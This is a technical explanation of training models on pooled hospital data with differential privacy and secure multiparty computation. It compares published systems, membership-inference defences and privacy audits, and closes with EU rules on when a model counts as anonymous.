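The noise has an average length of 2d/(nεΛ), where d is the number of weights. For the three hospitals, with 9,000 records, 101 weights, ε = 1 and Λ = 1, that is 0.022. More patients mean less noise, because each one has less influence on the model.

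This is why noise drawn jointly reduces accuracy less than noise that each hospital adds to its own model. A hospital with 3,000 records needs noise three times as long as the joint noise, 0.067. Averaging three such models cancels part of the noise but leaves a typical length of about 0.039, √3 times the joint figure. With m hospitals of equal size, the ratio is √m. Each local model is also trained on fewer patients.

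The method won a track of the 2021 iDASH competition on secure genome analysis. The task was to recognise a heart disease from 1,874 yes-or-no features, using 831 patients from one centre and 882 from another, with ε = 3. The jointly trained model was 86.25 per cent accurate and took about 15,000 seconds on two machines. Averaging two noisy local models gave 84.85 per cent in 0.27 seconds. With 429 test patients, the difference is six people. It grew when the same researchers divided the data among more owners, with ε = 1:

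| Data owners | Noise on each local model | Joint training and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.79% | 87.98% |
| 4 | 83.36% | 87.98% |
| 8 | 76.92% | 87.98% |

Joint noise also works when the owners hold different columns of the data, in which case they can't train complete local models to average.

The choice of servers affects the running time far more than the noise does. On cloud machines, the job took 9.9 hours with two servers, 76 seconds with three servers and passive security, and 500 seconds with three servers and active security. The three hospitals could therefore add this protection to their logistic regression with little delay.

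A strong penalty, however, limits the probabilities the model can produce. With Λ = 1 and records of length 1, the weights have a length of at most 1, so without a bias every probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Such a model can still sort patients correctly, but it can't predict a risk of 95 per cent. A penalty ten times smaller allows weights ten times as long but requires ten times as much noise. The formula holds only if the software adds the penalty to the average error per record. Some packages, including scikit-learn, add it to the total error, and the same setting then needs n times as much noise.

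### Clipping and noise on every gradient

For a deep network, nobody has a useful general limit on how far one record can move the final weights. The usual method, DP-SGD, instead limits each record's effect on every update. It shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a limit C, adds up the clipped gradients of a batch, and adds noise to the sum:

w ← w − (η/B) · (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

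Here B is the batch size, and the noise in each entry follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.

The earlier patient's gradient, (−0.5, −1), has a length of 1.118. With C = 1, the servers divide it by 1.118 to get (−0.447, −0.894). With σ = 2 and a batch of 128, the noise changes each entry of the average gradient by about 2/128 = 0.016.

Clipping is difficult on shares. It needs each record's gradient separately, which ordinary training avoids by multiplying whole matrices. For each record, the servers sum the squares of the gradient's entries, compute one divided by the square root of that sum, compare the result with the limit, and multiply the gradient by a scaling factor. They multiply even the gradients within the limit, so they don't learn which ones were too long.

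Approximation errors can break the guarantee. If the computed inverse square root is slightly too large, the servers leave a gradient longer than C, and the noise is then too small to hide it. Ruan and colleagues approximate the inverse square root by a polynomial and subtract 0.0048, which they prove is enough to keep the result below the true value. The clipped gradients may then be slightly too short, which slightly reduces accuracy without weakening privacy. Failures of local truncation are more dangerous because they can produce an enormous entry after clipping, so δ has to include the probability of such a failure over the whole run.

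Logistic regression doesn't need clipping if every record has a length of at most 1. Its gradient for a record x is (p − y) · x, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. Since p − y is always between −1 and 1, the gradient is never longer than the record.

DP-SGD also relies on keeping secret which records are in each batch. An attacker who doesn't know whether a patient's record was used in a step learns less from that step, so less noise is needed for the same ε. Ruan and colleagues therefore shuffle the shared records in an order that no party knows.

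### Who draws the noise

Drawing noise jointly for every gradient can require too much communication. In *Communication Efficient Secure and Private Multi-Party Deep Learning*, Das, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) estimate that an earlier two-party method would send 84 terabytes per step for a neural network with 79,510 weights, which would take at least a day over their connection. In their own protocol, each party draws noise on its own machine in about five seconds and adds it to its share of the gradient.

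A party that draws noise knows its own part. If it reveals that part to an attacker, the attacker can subtract it, and only the other parties' noise still protects the patients. Suppose four parties need a total variance of 1 to achieve the promised ε. The table shows how much variance remains when some of them reveal their parts:

| Variance drawn by each party | None reveals | One reveals | Two reveal | Three reveal |
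|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3/8, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1, as in Das and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint draw that no party knows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row assumes a protocol that tolerates three colluding parties.

The effect on ε depends on the noise's standard deviation, the square root of its variance. If each of the four parties adds a quarter of the necessary variance, one disclosure increases ε by about 15 per cent and three double it. If each adds three eighths, the noise remains sufficient when one party fails or discloses its noise, but not when two do. If each adds the full variance, one honest party is enough, but the model normally has to absorb four times the necessary variance, or twice the standard deviation.

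Das and colleagues measured how the noise affected accuracy on handwritten digits. The model was 94.1 per cent accurate without noise. With noise, it was 90.6 per cent accurate with two parties, 89.8 with five and 87.8 with ten. The ten-party accuracy is lower than the noiseless accuracy because the noise provides a guarantee that holds even if nine parties collude.

Drawing noise locally also requires a safeguard against cheating. A party that otherwise follows the protocol could submit zeros instead of noise, and the others would not notice. If every party is required to draw the full amount of noise, this cheating does not harm the other parties' patients, because each honest party's own noise is enough to protect them. A party could also ruin the model by adding far too much noise.

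### Accuracy and time compared

Ruan and colleagues reached the best combination of accuracy and speed by moving most of the work out of MPC. Each of three parties ran its photographs through a public network that turns an image into a list of features. The parties then trained only a logistic regression on shares, with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2, accuracy was 89.0 per cent in under 7 minutes with one software package and 88.2 per cent in 55 minutes with another. Training on the raw pixels instead lowered accuracy by more than 60 points.

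Pooling the data from three parties added little to these results, as one party training alone with the same ε reached 87.2 per cent. The gain was larger with ten parties, from 83.4 to 88.1 per cent. The public network had also been trained on similar photographs, and hospitals may not find a public network that suits their records as well.

Das and colleagues trained the whole network privately. With two parties and ε = 0.59, they reached 90.6 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits. They measured that accuracy in an ordinary program that performs the same fixed-point arithmetic as the MPC version, and timed only single steps under MPC. A step took 29 minutes, so the full run of 1,200 steps would take about 24 days.

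Their test on health records is less encouraging. A small network that predicts diabetes was 82.7 per cent accurate with DP and 86.0 per cent without. About 86 per cent of the people in that dataset do not have diabetes, so a model that always answered "no" would have done about as well as the network without DP and better than the network with it.

*Efficient, Secure, Differentially Private Deep Learning in the Two-Server Model* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptDP, which changes the network to suit clipping. ReLU has no upper limit, so large values can produce large gradients that lose much of their information when clipped. CryptDP uses a version of ReLU capped at 1. On CIFAR-10, the cap raised accuracy from 57.3 to 58.6 per cent at the same privacy level (ε = 6). Accuracy was 97.2 per cent on handwritten digits (ε = 3.46) and 86.1 per cent on pictures of clothing (ε = 4.47).

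CryptDP's published time of 643 seconds covers only activation functions, softmax, pooling and clipping, for five passes through 2,000 records. Clipping took 455 of those seconds. An approach built on an earlier protocol took 173,961 seconds for the same operations, and clipping accounted for almost all of that time.

Part of CryptDP's speed comes from a shortcut that seems to reveal too much. To find the sign of a hidden number a, one server picks a random b, and a second server sees the product ab in the clear. The sign of the product reveals the sign of a only if the product does not wrap round the modulus, so b has to be fairly small. But then the product also reveals other information about a. If the second server sees 15, it knows that a divides 15, and if it sees 0, a is almost certainly 0. Feng and colleagues argue that the server can't calculate a, which is a weaker guarantee than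 showing that it learns nothing about a. A project should settle whether this leak is acceptable before using the protocol.

| System | Noise added to | Task | Accuracy | ε | Time under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iDASH winner | Final weights | Heart disease, 1,713 patients | 86.3% | 3 | 4.2 hours |
| Ruan and colleagues | Gradients | CIFAR-10, with a public feature extractor | 88.2–89.0% | 2 | 7 or 55 minutes |
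| Das and colleagues | Gradients | Handwritten digits | 90.6% | 0.59 | About 24 days (projected) |
| CryptDP | Gradients | CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 6 | 11 minutes for some operations on 2,000 records |

Even the values of ε are not fully comparable. Ruan and colleagues compare datasets with and without one record, while Das and colleagues compare datasets in which one record replaces another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same procedure can have up to twice the ε under the second definition.

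*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for training deep networks on data divided by columns in which the clients hand only part of the training to several servers. The servers use MPC to combine the clients' models and features and to add noise to the released model.

### Noise on the answers

If a model already exists, or DP would make it too inaccurate, the hospitals can change the scores it returns instead. SIGuard does this on secret shares held by three servers. It builds on MemGuard, an earlier defence for ordinary models. The model's owner first trains a small classifier that imitates an attacker by guessing membership from a list of scores. For each query, the servers search for the smallest change to the scores that brings this classifier's guess to even odds without changing the predicted label.

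MemGuard repeats its search until it succeeds, and the number of repetitions differs between members and non-members. A client who colluded with a server could count them. Wang and colleagues therefore use a fixed number, and found settings that need 30 repetitions instead of up to 1,800. For ResNet34, an image network, the defence adds 1.1 seconds to the 3.29 seconds that a CIFAR-10 query takes on a local network. On a simulated wide-area network with 20 milliseconds of delay, it adds about two minutes.

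SIGuard reduced the shadow-model attack almost to guessing on CIFAR-10, from 57.6 to 50.3 per cent accuracy. Other attacks still worked. The table compares the best of five attacks with and without the defence, using equal numbers of members and non-members:

| Data | Best attack without SIGuard | Best attack with SIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 62.0% | 57.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 82.6% | 67.9% |
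| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 77.0% | 61.6% |
| Location30 (places visited) | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Texas100 (hospital stays) | 78.0% | 72.6% |

On the hospital data, the defence reduced LiRA's accuracy only from 72.70 to 72.55 per cent. It did better against attacks that aim for very few false alarms. On Location30, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA found nearly 10 per cent of members without the defence and less than 1 per cent with it.

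SIGuard has no equivalent of ε. Its proof shows that the servers learn nothing from computing the noise, but its claim to stop membership inference assumes that MemGuard works perfectly, which the table contradicts. An attacker who knows the defence can train shadow models, pass their outputs through a copy of it, and look for remaining signs of membership. Wang and colleagues considered attackers who repeat a query or reverse their guesses, and they made the noise the same for identical queries so that repetition gains nothing. They did not report testing an attacker who retrains against the defence. Label-only attacks also remain possible, because SIGuard never changes the label.

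It leaves the predicted label, and so the model's accuracy, unchanged, whereas DP-SGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.7 to 44.4 per cent in the same study. Ruan and colleagues showed on the same photographs that a public feature extractor can avoid most of that loss, so the hospitals should try one before they settle for a defence without a bound.

Adding noise to answers can also give a DP guarantee. *PRICURE* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) describes a system in which several owners' models answer a query under MPC and an aggregator adds noise to the combined prediction. On hospital data, the noise reduced the accuracy of a membership attack by up to 9.02 per cent. But the owners and clients have to trust the aggregator, which sees the exact prediction before adding the noise. Each answer also uses up some of the privacy budget, and 100 answers with ε = 0.1 each can add up to ε = 10, so the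 method suits a service that answers few queries.

### Attacking the model before release

Before the hospitals release anything, they should attack the model themselves. Each hospital can use some of its training patients as members and similar held-back patients as non-members. Both groups should come from the same years and departments, because otherwise the attack may detect those differences instead of membership. The tests should include attacks by a fellow trainer who poisons data and by attackers who know every defence in use.

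The test should measure how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. With 1,000 held-back patients, a rate of 0.1 per cent means one false alarm, which is too few for a reliable measurement. The hospitals would need several thousand held-back patients or have to settle for a rate of about 1 per cent.

DP sets a ceiling on the result. In the definition, let S be all the models for which the attack answers "member". The two probabilities are then the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates, so

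TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack should find more than about 0.74 per cent of members if ε is 2, or 40 per cent if ε is 6. The formula can also be used to calculate a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. On the Texas data, LiRA found 33.2 per cent of members at that false-positive rate in a model trained without DP, so any ε claimed for such a model would have to be at least ln(332), or 5.8.

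Ordinary patients make this a weak test, because the guarantee has to hold for the most exposed record imaginable. An auditor can therefore plant records that a model is likely to memorise:

1. The auditor invents 200 strange records, for example with random features and an unlikely outcome.
2. The auditor tosses a coin for each record. If it lands heads, a hospital adds the record to its training data.
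3. After training, an attacker who has all 200 records but not the results of the tosses guesses which ones the model trained on.

If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 per cent for ε = 1, so the attacker should get at most about 146 of 200 guesses right. A score of 170 or more would occur by luck in fewer than one run in a thousand, so it would show that the model does not meet the promised ε. A low score proves much less, since a better attack might succeed.

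About 100 strange records among 9,000 could make the model slightly worse, so the hospitals can run the test in a rehearsal and train the released model without those records. If they rehearse with a plaintext twin, they also have to test the noise in the MPC program, because the twin would not reveal a fault in it. In a rehearsal on public data, they can open 10,000 noise values and check that the variance is close to its target, usually within 3 per cent. They should repeat this with one party missing, and check that a restarted run does not reuse old random numbers.

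Somebody should also recalculate ε independently. In one example with ten parties, Das and colleagues give values of 0.172, 0.232 and 0.540 when one, five and nine parties are corrupt. Their formula gives these numbers only with base-10 logarithms, but its derivation uses natural logarithms, which give about 0.26, 0.35 and 0.80. Their proof also assumes that each record enters each batch independently at random, but their software shuffles the records and divides them into fixed-size batches. An attack on the model might never reveal these discrepancies.

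### When European law treats a model as anonymous

Such tests also matter legally, because European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. To treat a model as anonymous, they must find it very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries. They have to consider all the means that the developer or somebody else is reasonably likely to use.

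The Opinion lists resistance to membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data among the evidence regulators can consider. It also mentions differential privacy, limits on outputs and the developer's documentation, but sets no maximum for ε or for an attack's success rate. Training under MPC does not by itself make a model anonymous, because anonymity depends on what people can get out of the finished model. The hospitals should record which attacks they ran, what the attackers knew, and how they calculated ε.

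France's regulator, the CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on how developers should analyse and document whether their model falls under the law. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case did not involve AI models, but similar reasoning could matter when one organisation holds the weights and another sees only labels.
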